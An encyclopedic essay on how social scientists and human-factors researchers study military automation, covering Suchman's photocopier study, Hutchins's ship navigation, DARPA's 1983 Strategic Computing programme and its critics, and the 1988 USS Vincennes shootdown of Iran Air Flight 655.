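# Anthropology, science and technology studies and human-computer interaction in the study of military automation

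## How researchers study people working with machines

Military automation means giving machines parts of the work of war that people used to do, such as sorting radar tracks, watching video or choosing what to attack. Some of these machines are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Others are decision-support systems, software that gathers data and recommends options, such as targets, to a person who formally decides. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers have written about both at length. A smaller body of research covers what operators, analysts and commanders do with the machines hour by hour, and what the designers assumed about users, enemies and situations.

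Researchers from several fields study how people work with machines. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technologies, and how these gain authority. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies and designs how people use computers. Anthropologists bring ethnography, research based on long observation of people's everyday activity or on taking part in it. Human factors, the engineering and psychology of fitting machines and tasks to human abilities, is older than STS or HCI, and much of it grew up in military laboratories. Researchers in all these fields use the term "sociotechnical system" for the people, machines, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome, but they disagree about which parts of that system to study.

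Several of the founding studies have nothing to do with weapons. One of the most influential is about a photocopier.

### The photocopier

In the early 1980s, users of a large Xerox copier complained that it was "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, since even a complex copier is a fairly simple machine. Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices. They were plainly confused, but she could not tell by eye what was going wrong, so she turned to videotape. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) analyses recordings of first-time users, alone or in pairs, operating the same copier with a computer attached. The computer ran an "expert help system" meant to teach people to use the machine as they went along.

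The program first displayed questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound and what sort of copies the user wanted. The answers filled in a job specification, which determined the stored plan the program used, a list of steps with conditions attached. The program then worked backwards from the last step, checking whether the copier's current state met the conditions for it (control panel set, document handler raised, cover closed). If a condition was unmet, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it and displayed the instructions for that step. The last instruction on each such display called for an action that the sensors could detect, and when they detected it, the program ran the check again.

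The sensors registered very little. They could detect a cover closing, but not a page on the glass, the marks on the page, or anything the users said. The designers therefore assumed that if the right effect occurred at the right point in the plan, the user must have understood the instruction.

Suchman laid out her transcripts in four columns. From left to right, they showed what users said and did that the machine could not register, the few actions it could register, what the machine displayed or did, and the designers' reason for that response. Reading across, she could see where the users' version of events differed from the one built into the program.

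One pair found that their original was too big for standard paper and ran the job again with reduction. The cover was still closed, so the program skipped the instructions for placing the document and went straight to the one for starting. One of the users had correctly predicted this from her memory of the previous run, although the program kept no record of that run.

Later the same pair had made a loose master copy of a bound document and wanted to print two-sided copies from it. They considered this the same job, so they left their answers unchanged. The program displayed the instructions for copying a bound document again. They tried opening and shutting part of the copier to get past this ("Maybe it'll think we're done"), and finally changed the answer about binding.

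The users brought habits from conversation. They took a new instruction as a sign that their last action had been right, and silence as a sign that they had not finished. They took a repeated instruction to mean either "do it again" or "you did it wrong". These habits are sensible among people, but the copier could also repeat an instruction because a user's action had returned it to an earlier state, which doesn't happen in conversation. Told to close the "document cover", several users shut the whole hinged attachment that contained it, so the program went back to displaying the instruction to open the attachment. One pair took this for the next step, and so for confirmation that they had done the last one correctly, even though one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything to the left, as instructed, but "just banged it down".

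In a case that Suchman calls a garden path, two users wanted four copies of an unbound document several pages long. Older copiers took one page at a time, but this one took the whole stack. The users put in only page one. The sensors detected paper in the handler, so the program displayed the instruction to start. The users read that as approval and pressed the button, and the machine made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, and looked to the display. The display correctly showed that the copies were finished, which fit both her understanding and the designers'. She took out page one and put in page two. According to the stored plan, the job was over and the original was still in the handler, so the program displayed an instruction to remove it. She thought this meant the page she had already moved, so she waited for the machine, while the program could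 not continue until she removed the page in the handler.

Every display made sense to the users as they read it, and every sensor signal fitted the plan, so neither they nor the machine could detect the misunderstanding. Anyone in the room who knew the copier would have caught the mistake when she asked her question, but the machine could not register speech.

The reverse also happened. A pair who wanted five copies of a bound document got one, because the procedure first produces a single unbound master copy. They wrongly concluded that something had failed, and the program could only show them the next step.

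### Plans and situated action

Suchman used these tapes to argue against a view that she attributed to many researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the time. As she summarises it, purposeful action derives from a plan that prescribes it at any level of detail, so understanding what someone is doing means recognising their plan. She proposed the alternative of situated action, in which people work out what to do in response to particular circumstances, with plans as one resource rather than the cause of what they do.

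In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of them. The traveller still has to match the map to the terrain on the spot, and Suchman points out that studying the map won't show how they do this. The designers of the copier she studied had written a good plan, but they treated each sensor signal as proof that the user was at the step the plan predicted.

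People do this matching readily, even when there is nothing to match. Suchman retells an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The counsellor answered at random, but the students took the answers as advice. When two answers contradicted each other, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more since the first or had some deeper reason. Suchman thinks the same habit explains why people found intelligence in DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program. It may also help to explain automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or despite contrary evidence, because an operator can usually think of a reason why a recommendation might be right.

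Suchman argues that the vagueness of plans suits them to action whose details nobody can know in advance, and on the tapes the stored plan often brought up the right instruction. The study therefore does not show that plans are useless. It also does not show how often people and machines misunderstand each other, because she chose novices and gave them tasks she already knew caused trouble.

Suchman's findings about the copier also don't show that machines can never act well in an open situation. The copier failed because it had a handful of sensors and a fixed table of what their signals meant. Suchman concedes in a footnote that a simple check for more than one page would have caught the garden path, though she adds that such a check is a substitute for listening to the user, and that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. Software that processes speech and video now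 has access to much of what filled her left-hand column, but a study of a copier from 1985 can't show whether it uses that access well.

Suchman's 1984 dissertation became a book in 1987, with a revised edition in 2007, and readers have differed over how much it claims. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls it a landmark among principled challenges to "strong" AI, roughly the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Suchman is more guarded in *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), where she says she took care at the start not to argue about the essential nature of humans and machines. Given that caution, her later claim to a United Nations meeting that nobody could automate "situational awareness" is strong enough to need its own evidence.

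### A ship's position, worked out by ten people

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, was working as a civilian psychologist for a US Navy laboratory in San Diego. In November 1980 he spent most of a week below decks on a Navy ship, studying how its crew ran the steam plant. For the last hours of the trip he went up to the bridge, where he logged 61 engine and helm orders in 75 minutes. The navigators caught his attention there, and some years later he went back to sea to study them. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins treats the navigation team, rather than any one member, as the unit that thinks.

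The argument for this is based on how a large ship fixed its position near land. Charles Bazerman describes the routine in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) on the book. Up to ten people repeat it about every three minutes. On a signal, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight landmarks through an instrument that gives a compass bearing for each. They read the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who logs them and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws the three bearings on the chart with a tool like a protractor, and the ship is in the small triangle where the lines cross. Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water. The sailor on the wing of the bridge only has to find a tower, read a scale and speak at the right moment. Senior people understand the whole routine, but no one person is aware of everything going on in it at any moment.

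Hutchins argues that knowledge of the ship's position moves between people and instruments, changing form from a sighting to a spoken number to a log entry to a pencil line. He calls this spread of thinking over people and instruments distributed cognition, and he argues that a group can have abilities and failings that nobody could predict from its members. In one chapter he models groups as networks of simple simulated minds and finds that more communication is not always better, because members who influence one another strongly from the start can settle on a shared interpretation before they have weighed the evidence. The book also follows the team through a mechanical breakdown that ruined its normal routine. The sailors improvised a new division of labour, which soon became routine too.

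Reviewers disagreed about what the theory adds. Bruno Latour, the sociologist of science, wrote approvingly in the same symposium that Hutchins had shown cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals. Button, reviewing the book separately, admired the ethnography but called Hutchins a "cognitive science imperialist" for extending the vocabulary of computation to social life. Researchers can use the method without settling this dispute. Its practical lesson for the study of weapons is that naming one person may not answer the question "who knew?"

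If knowing and deciding are spread over a crew, its software and its headquarters, it becomes harder to say who is to blame. In *Openings*, Suchman (2018) writes that STS researchers are preoccupied with how agency shifts around in complex systems, but that calling the central people to account depends on legal and moral rules that single them out.

### Supervisory control and situational awareness

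Human-factors researchers had a more practical worry about automation. As machines took over the steady work of flying or running a plant, the person left in charge had less to do but no less responsibility. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed. The US National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Intervening well takes practice and attention, but long, uneventful shifts give people little practice and wear down their attention.

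The best-known scale for deciding how much to automate has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording that later writers usually repeat, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Military writers draw much the same line between levels 5 and 6 when they distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve an action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can stop it.

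In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the single scale into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system might classify every aircraft in range automatically but leave firing entirely to a person. On the old scale this would look like modest automation, but separating the stages shows that the person who fires may be relying on a judgment that no human made. They proposed that designers judge any such mixture first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of mistakes.

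Engineers liked the scale, perhaps too much. Sheridan himself was surprised that people took the levels more seriously than anyone had expected. Critics object that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a well-designed machine might increase both. Some researchers also doubt that such models predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the field should move from constrained artificial situations toward real ones. Their position comes from within human factors and is close to what the ethnographers had been urging.

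Every later dispute also draws on the idea of situational awareness. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) gave what became the standard definition, which is perceiving what is around one, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A helmsman may see a buoy, realise that the ship has drifted out of the channel, and foresee that it will run aground in a few minutes. He can fail at any of these three steps. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits, and designers can make displays that demand less of both. The definition also lets researchers measure situational awareness. In a common test, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, and asks the operator what was on them and what was about to happen.

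### What counts as evidence, and as an explanation

The two users with their four copies of page one make a convenient test, because each tradition would explain that small accident differently.

A human-factors researcher would say that the users lost track of the machine's state because the display did not show how many pages it was set to copy. The researcher would add the number to the display, test the old and new versions with enough people to compare errors, and trust the explanation if errors fell. Evidence in this tradition is mostly measurement under controlled conditions, and a good explanation identifies a fixable mismatch between the task and human abilities.

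A researcher working in Hutchins's manner would trace the information. The output tray showed that the copier had printed only page one, and one of the users said so, but the information never reached a point where it could have changed the next step. The evidence in this approach is recordings, logs and instruments, and the explanation has to show where information was lost or altered along its route.

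Suchman would ask what information each party had at each moment. She wants a record that exists independently of the analyst, so that colleagues can inspect it and disagree, and her explanation is finished when each action makes sense from the position of the person who took it. She also gives a reason to be wary of explaining accidents in the usual way, by comparing people's conduct with the rulebook. Instructions never mention everything a person must do to carry them out. Nobody notices these unstated actions when things go well, but when things go badly, people tend to defend the instructions and look for a fault among the unstated actions, of which there are always many. An inquiry that begins from the written procedure will therefore nearly always find that somebody departed from it, whether or not the departure mattered.

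Her kind of explanation can show how a mistake made sense, but not that a different display or another crew would have avoided it. A patient enough analyst can probably make almost any action look reasonable, including a negligent one. The experimenters have better tools for establishing what would have prevented an accident, provided that their simulation resembles the real thing, which is hard to achieve for weapons in combat.

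### The terms of targeting

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, from detecting something to attacking it and assessing the result. They call these steps the targeting process, or the kill chain. Planners may prepare some targets well in advance and build up a file on each. For targets that turn up at short notice, American doctrine lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list is a plan in Suchman's sense. It gives the order of the work, but an analyst still has to judge whether the tube on a man's shoulder is a launcher or a length of pipe.

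Positive identification is the military standard for how sure people must be that a person or object is a lawful target. American rules of engagement have commonly defined it as "reasonable certainty", without specifying a probability. This is a state of mind, and in practice several people may have to reach it together while looking at different screens, or at none.

Both rest on the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Much of the difficulty in recent wars has been deciding what counts as a "direct part" when fighters wear no uniform.

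### Who gets to look

Suchman could film people at a copier because she worked for the company that made it. Hutchins gained access to a warship because he worked for the Navy, which had let him choose his own subject. He disguised the names of the ship and the sailors and published his transcripts. Choosing targets is much more secret than steering a ship into San Diego harbour, and researchers who want to study it have rarely had anything like his freedom.

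Suchman turned to military technology after moving to Lancaster University in 2000. She told Gross that she has found no way to study it ethnographically, mainly because she lacks access, so she relies on archives and other people's reports. Microsoft once invited her to advise on the ethics of a headset it was developing for American infantry. She briefly saw this as a fine chance for fieldwork, but when she asked about the terms, she learned that she would never be able to discuss it publicly.

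Most outside researchers have to rely on documents. When a strike goes wrong, a military inquiry may collect more detailed recordings and testimony than any ethnographer could, and part of this material may later become public. But officers from the same armed forces choose the inquiry's questions, and officials black out passages, often those about rules of engagement or what a sensor can detect. Researchers have almost no independent records of air strikes like the one Suchman considered essential for studying how people used a photocopier.

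Researchers who get close access to military crews tend to belong to the military. Timothy Cullen, who studied Reaper drone crews, was an Air Force officer, whereas the anthropologist M. C. Elish studied drone crews as an outsider. A serving officer knows the jargon and can be in the room while crews work, but also has a career and a security clearance to protect.

Some of the outsiders are declared opponents of the weapons. Suchman belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Openings* she says that her research projects start partly from a concern with something in the world that she hopes to change, and that before this work she had spent her life avoiding contact with the military. Her commitment is a reason to check the details, though it doesn't make her wrong. In the same essay she describes a legitimate target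 as an opponent who is engaged in combat and poses an "imminent threat", but under the law of war an enemy soldier is generally a lawful target even when asleep in barracks. Readers can catch this mistake because the law is public, whereas hardly anyone could notice if an officer misreported what a crew said in a classified control room.

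## The Strategic Computing programme of 1983 and its critics

While Suchman was studying people at a photocopier, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was planning software to advise fighter pilots and admirals. Much of it would consist of expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) describes a programme that would cost about $600 million over its first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. The money would pay for faster chips, new computer designs, and software for vision, speech understanding and reasoning. Three demonstrations, one each for the Army, the Air Force and the Navy, would show how these technologies could be used.

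DARPA justified the programme with a story about a recent conflict in which one side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could make it. Engineers at home had to recreate the problem, reprogram the radar and fly the new software out, which took several days. DARPA concluded that war was becoming less predictable and that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt. It argued that people could quickly change the rules of an expert system when the enemy did something new, but somebody would still have to notice the new tactic and work out what the rule should be.

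### Three machines and their users

The Army's demonstration was an autonomous land vehicle for scouting, with nobody on board. A soldier would give it a destination and some limits on its route. It would drive up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look for targets when it arrived and report what it found. DARPA also mentioned resupply and "weapons delivery" as possible jobs. The vehicle would replace a scouting crew with one person who set the goal and read the report. DARPA's description allows for unexpected obstacles and terrain that doesn't match the map, but not for an enemy trying to fool the vehicle, which is odd given the radar story.

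The Air Force's "pilot's associate" would help the pilot rather than replace him. DARPA described pilots as "regularly overwhelmed" by incoming data and by dozens of switches and knobs. The associate would take over routine chores, watch for early signs of a malfunction, and act on its own where the pilot had told it to in advance. For example, he might instruct it to reset the controls to a sensitivity he preferred if enemy fire damaged a wing. It would also give novices the advice of experienced pilots on their first day of combat. The design depends on the assumptions that chores can be separated cleanly from tactics, that good pilots can express their skill as rules, and that a pilot can know on the ground what he will want in a damaged aircraft.

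For the Navy, DARPA proposed a battle-management system for the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. It would rank the enemy's possible intentions by likelihood, propose courses of action, simulate the outcome of each and explain which looked best. Once the commander had chosen, it would write and distribute the plan, compare events with the simulation, and revise its rules after each phase of the fighting. Formally this is a decision-support system because the commander decides, but he would be choosing among options the system had generated, relying on its forecasts about a kind of war that DARPA had just called increasingly unpredictable.

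### The critics

In October 1981 researchers at Xerox PARC, where Suchman worked, started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. The list grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of the group, describes early discussions, often led by Suchman, about whether to argue that computerised weapons were wrong or that they wouldn't work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers, and the group's early publications mostly did.

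Smith, Suchman and Severo Ornstein, who had earlier worked on a computerised air-defence system, published an assessment of the DARPA plan in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it that spring. They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations, but not to the basic technology, military projects as such, or AI as a field.

They start from the claim that any computer system, with or without AI, responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations. People can handle situations outside such limits because they draw on a huge background of experience in ways nobody can predict. If you give a friend directions to your house, you don't mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because you trust the friend to cope. Nobody could list everything the friend might need to know, so nobody could program it either. An unforeseen event is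 therefore liable to make the system do something bizarre, and DARPA itself says that war is full of such events.

The critics drew their evidence from the American missile-warning system, which regularly gave false alarms. The rising moon and a flock of geese had each set it off. On another occasion a failing chip had falsely indicated incoming missiles, and on another an operator had loaded a training tape on the wrong drive. Each time, people with common sense had stepped in, and they had always had enough time to do so.

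The assessment also quotes a 1984 Senate hearing on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against Soviet missiles. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." The three critics took this as a sign that officials believed computers could correct human judgment. The remark is weaker evidence of that belief than it seems, because *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that Cooper was losing his temper with the senators. He also privately expected the missile shield to fail and was glad to move the work out of his agency.

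As Finn and DuPont show, CPSR argued that nobody could test the missile shield realistically. Nobody could rehearse a full Soviet attack, so the first real test would be the first use, and an unexpected kind of attack might defeat the shield even then. People often credit these critics with making the same argument about Strategic Computing, but it isn't in the assessment. The argument applies only partly to the programme's three demonstrations. DARPA planned to try the pilot's associate with combat pilots in simulators and then in research aircraft, and an army can drive a robot scout around a training range for as long as it likes. Simulating an enemy who has studied the machine and wants to beat it is much harder.

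### The defence, and what the money bought

DARPA's case for the programme varied with the audience. It emphasised new money and equipment to computer scientists, useful machines to officers, and the threat from Japan to Congress. The Japanese government had announced a large AI project in 1981. Cooper thought the Japanese were far behind after visiting the country, but he later admitted to using the threat "unabashedly".

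The plan itself contained a better defence of the programme. Pilots and staffs already had more information than they could handle, and weapons were getting faster. Against nuclear missiles, DARPA expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because nothing else could react in time. If the forces were going to depend on computers anyway, it made sense to want more flexible ones. The critics answered that earlier military technology had helped create the speed and complexity that the new systems were meant to manage.

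Some of the Pentagon's own advisers also had doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, sat on a Pentagon advisory panel that endorsed the programme in 1984. He feared that a generation of bright young scientists would waste their time on problems that weren't yet ready to be solved. Another member, Robert Everett, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power.

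The results were mixed. By the programme's end in 1993, software could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and work on understanding English had also beaten its targets. But the speech target assumed moderate noise and a speaker under little stress, unlike the conditions a pilot faces in combat. The original goal for noisy places was only 500 words, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

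Computer vision did worst. Time magazine reported that the $900,000 prototype of the land vehicle confused shadows and logs and got mixed up at intersections. DARPA also paid two companies to build a general-purpose expert system that other contractors could fill with their own rules. It hoped for 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second. Neither company managed it, so the contractors wrote narrower programs for each job. However, one company's tool served as the prototype for a system that let the commander of the Pacific fleet simulate and compare campaign strategies, which was at least part of the battle manager's purpose.

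### How the critique has aged

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote that expert systems had less common sense than a small child, and cited machine translation as an example of an unfulfilled promise in AI. Machine translation is now routine. Programs trained on enormous quantities of text can answer everyday questions for which nobody wrote a rule, and driverless taxis carry passengers through American cities. The critics were right that people can't write down everything they know, and this was a good reason to doubt expert systems. But it didn't justify doubting machines in general, because a machine can learn much of the same knowledge from examples.

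Their point about unforeseen situations is harder to dismiss, because it applies however capable the machine is. People still have to decide what a weapon or advisory system should do and which trials would show that it does so. With software that learns, examples and test scenarios specify much of what written rules used to, and engineers have to choose them before they know what the enemy will try. A better machine will cope with more surprises, perhaps with more than a tired officer would. But a commander can't infer from a high score on known scenarios how the machine will behave against an opponent who has found its equivalent of the four-way split.

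The same goes for people, as the critics conceded when they wrote that in some circumstances there may be no way to make reliable decisions "with computers or with humans". The false alarms show the value of having time to look again, which a system that must react in seconds takes away, however good its judgment. They don't prove that people have better judgment than machines, and one of them was an operator's mistake.

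### Military grant calls since 2007

The critics also disliked what the programme might do to their field. DARPA had been central to launching American computer science, largely by funding general research, but the new plan tied that research to military goals and timetables. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls the strain when this once benevolent sponsor "became militant and politicized".

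Four decades later, Suchman returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman 2024), which examines the Department of Defense's calls for grant applications from researchers. They began with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, of which 9,292 came from the Department. Keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to help search the collection, group the yearly reissues of a call, and sort passages by theme. They then closely read selections from the calls of three long-running basic research programmes and from a set of 101 DARPA documents that mention AI.

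The Department of Defense defines basic research as work with no specific application in mind, and many academics regard it as morally different from work on weapons. Widder and colleagues found that the Department's calls for proposals blur this distinction. A 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research requires a link to long-term national security needs, and an Army call for basic research on laser sensing gives aiming artillery as a possible use. The calls also tie research on how people use machines to military purposes. In 2016 one programme called for brain-computer connections to help people recover from brain injuries, but later versions called for connections that would integrate soldiers with AI. In a 2020 call, DARPA asked for a way to estimate a soldier's emotions from a head-mounted camera that can't see the soldier's face.

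Some funding calls describe the situations their writers had in mind. In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions and predict the next one. A diagram shows a boy carrying a box up to a soldier, with the prediction that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot the boy. By 2022 a similar call once again had a human analyst working with the machine.

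Reading the funding calls in order, Widder and colleagues noticed a habit they call "one small problem", in which the writers praise a technique, admit that it fails under realistic conditions, and offer money to fix it. The calls were at first harsher on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. One from 2018 describes its "crippling fragility", and several banned it. From about 2020 the calls treat its military use as inevitable while still listing its flaws. Widder and colleagues object that one such call relied on the success of self-driving cars, which in 2020 had not got beyond limited trials, and that a 2021 call gave no evidence for its forecast that autonomous systems would do many cyber tasks within ten years. Neither objection has held up well, since self-driving cars are now past limited trials and AI already does many of those tasks.

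Techniques that have become fashionable in universities also shape the calls. Over successive revisions of one 2013 call, "belief formation", a topic in social science, became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. Widder and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment".

A call for proposals shows what an agency hoped to buy, but not who won the money, what they did with it, or whether they would have done the same work anyway. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the contracts would add to theirs, and they describe their readings as indicative. They give telling examples but don't count how many basic-research calls mention the battlefield. They are also open about their views and funding. Their acknowledgements sarcastically thank Carnegie Mellon University for inspiring the paper with its enthusiasm for the military. The university gets 42%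 of its research funding from the Department, and Gururaja notes that military money partly supports his own work.

### Whether to take the money

Researchers who accept such grants can answer that somebody ought to be fixing the flaws. In 2021 DARPA called for machines that can respond to "events not predicted at design time", and the inability to do so is very nearly the weakness that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described. If everyone who worries about that weakness refuses to work on it, the armed forces may well field the machines anyway, and the machines will be worse. Insiders also learn things that outsiders can't. The computer scientist David Parnas sat on an advisory panel for the missile shield, resigned in 1985, and explained why its software could not meet its goals in a series of papers that CPSR circulated.

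Parnas made his case by leaving, though, while Brooks and Everett stayed and their doubts ended up in the back of a report on a programme that was already under way. The safety argument itself also has a difficulty, because armed forces make more use of machines that are reliable. A 2022 DARPA call describes trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". If a researcher halves a system's error rate, commanders may use it in places where they would never have risked the old one, so the total harm could rise or fall. Refusing to do the work does not guarantee that it stops, either. Google employees protested against their company's work on drone video, and Palantir is now the main contractor for the system that grew out of that work.

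## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

In the false missile alarms that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described, people always had time to check again. On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible attacker and deciding to shoot. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai. Rogers's crew thought it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. He fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

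The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a long-range radar, computers and anti-aircraft missiles. The radar tracks many aircraft at once, and the computers give each one a track number and update its details, which the crew reads in a control room called the combat information centre. Aegis could automate most of the steps up to firing, but that morning people identified the aircraft and Rogers turned the firing key himself. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), he compared the tapes of Aegis's data with the crew's testimony and found that they disagreed.

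### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at its helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate had opened fire on them at 10:13, Iranian time. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and captains' orders now allowed them to fire first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Over the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

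At 10:17 the radar picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as his instructions required. The identification supervisor looked through the airline timetable at his console but missed the flight, which was late. (How late is oddly hard to say, since Fogarty gives the scheduled departure as 9:50 in one place and 9:59 in another.)

The crew began sending radio warnings at 10:19. About a minute later the supervisor announced that the aircraft was sending a code used by Iranian F-14s. One of the ship's guns jammed, and an officer ordered a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room. At 10:21 Rogers's adviser on air threats told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander, who had no live data to check the identification,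 agreed but said to warn the aircraft first. An officer in the control room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at 10:22, because nobody had detected the radar emissions he expected from a fighter. When it was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the headsets that it was losing height. According to the tapes, it was above 11,000 feet and still climbing. Rogers fired at 10:24, when the aircraft was ten miles away, and the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet.

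The airliner's crew never answered the warnings. Most gave only the course, speed and position of an unidentified aircraft. About half went out on a military frequency, including one addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The frigate USS Sides sent the only warning that included Flight 655's transponder code, within a minute of the launch. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with two control centres, was probably not listening to the civilian distress channel.

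### The wrong signal and the missing altitude

A transponder replies to a radio query with a code. Military aircraft can reply in what the Navy calls Mode II or Mode III, while civilian aircraft use Mode III. On the tapes, Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, with the code 6760, and the Aegis file on the aircraft never contained any other mode or code.

The identification supervisor, however, was also using a separate device that received replies from one chosen distance. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the selection for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the device kept receiving replies from the airfield because an operator had to change the distance by hand. Layers in the air that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea's surface. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably picked up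 a military aircraft parked on the ground. Another operator then typed an F-14 label next to the airliner's symbol on one of the large screens, where the senior officers could see it.

The ship's four large screens, each 42 inches square, gave a view from above, with lines for speed and direction. They could not show altitude as it changed. To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and read a number on a small display at his own console. The display did not indicate whether the number was rising or falling, so he had to remember the last reading and compare.

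Most officers instead heard the altitude over their headsets. One circuit was meant for a few coordinators, but so many others had joined it that the sound deteriorated and the crew had to keep switching to another. The information coordinator thought the officer directly above him was weak and inexperienced, so he took on the job of keeping the command team informed, speaking at every pause and eventually shouting. Rogers's air adviser, who was also handling radio traffic with other commanders, passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers's own display was set to show the gunboats. In the terms Hutchins used for ship navigation, Aegis had the right altitude all along, but it did not reach the one person who could fire.

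### An open-ocean system in a crowded strait

The Navy had developed Aegis to protect aircraft carriers on the open ocean from massed attacks by Soviet aircraft and missiles. There, long-range radar gives a crew time to think, there are few airliners, and an aircraft flying straight at the fleet is a reasonable cause for concern. In the Gulf, airline routes covered at least half the navigable water, and one control centre alone handled more than 1,775 commercial flights a week. The radar first detected the airliner when it was only 47 miles away.

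Flight 655's route was a corridor 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of Rogers's adviser showed it as a single line. The plane was between three and four miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers counted its distance from the centre as a sign of hostility, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

Fogarty concluded that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. He added that in waters like the Persian Gulf, altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, but the large screens did not show it. Days after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beyond Visual Range* (1988) that Pentagon experts had known for years that weapons fired at unseen aircraft had no sure way of identifying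 them.

### Stress and "scenario fulfilment"

Fogarty had to explain why several people remembered a descent that never happened. Drawing on advice from Navy medical officers, he suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is convinced of a situation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. On this account, the information coordinator believed he was watching an F-14, expected it to attack, and so reported an attack. Fogarty also allowed for the simpler possibility that the coordinator called out the range, which was shrinking, and his listeners took it for altitude, or that he confused the two figures himself.

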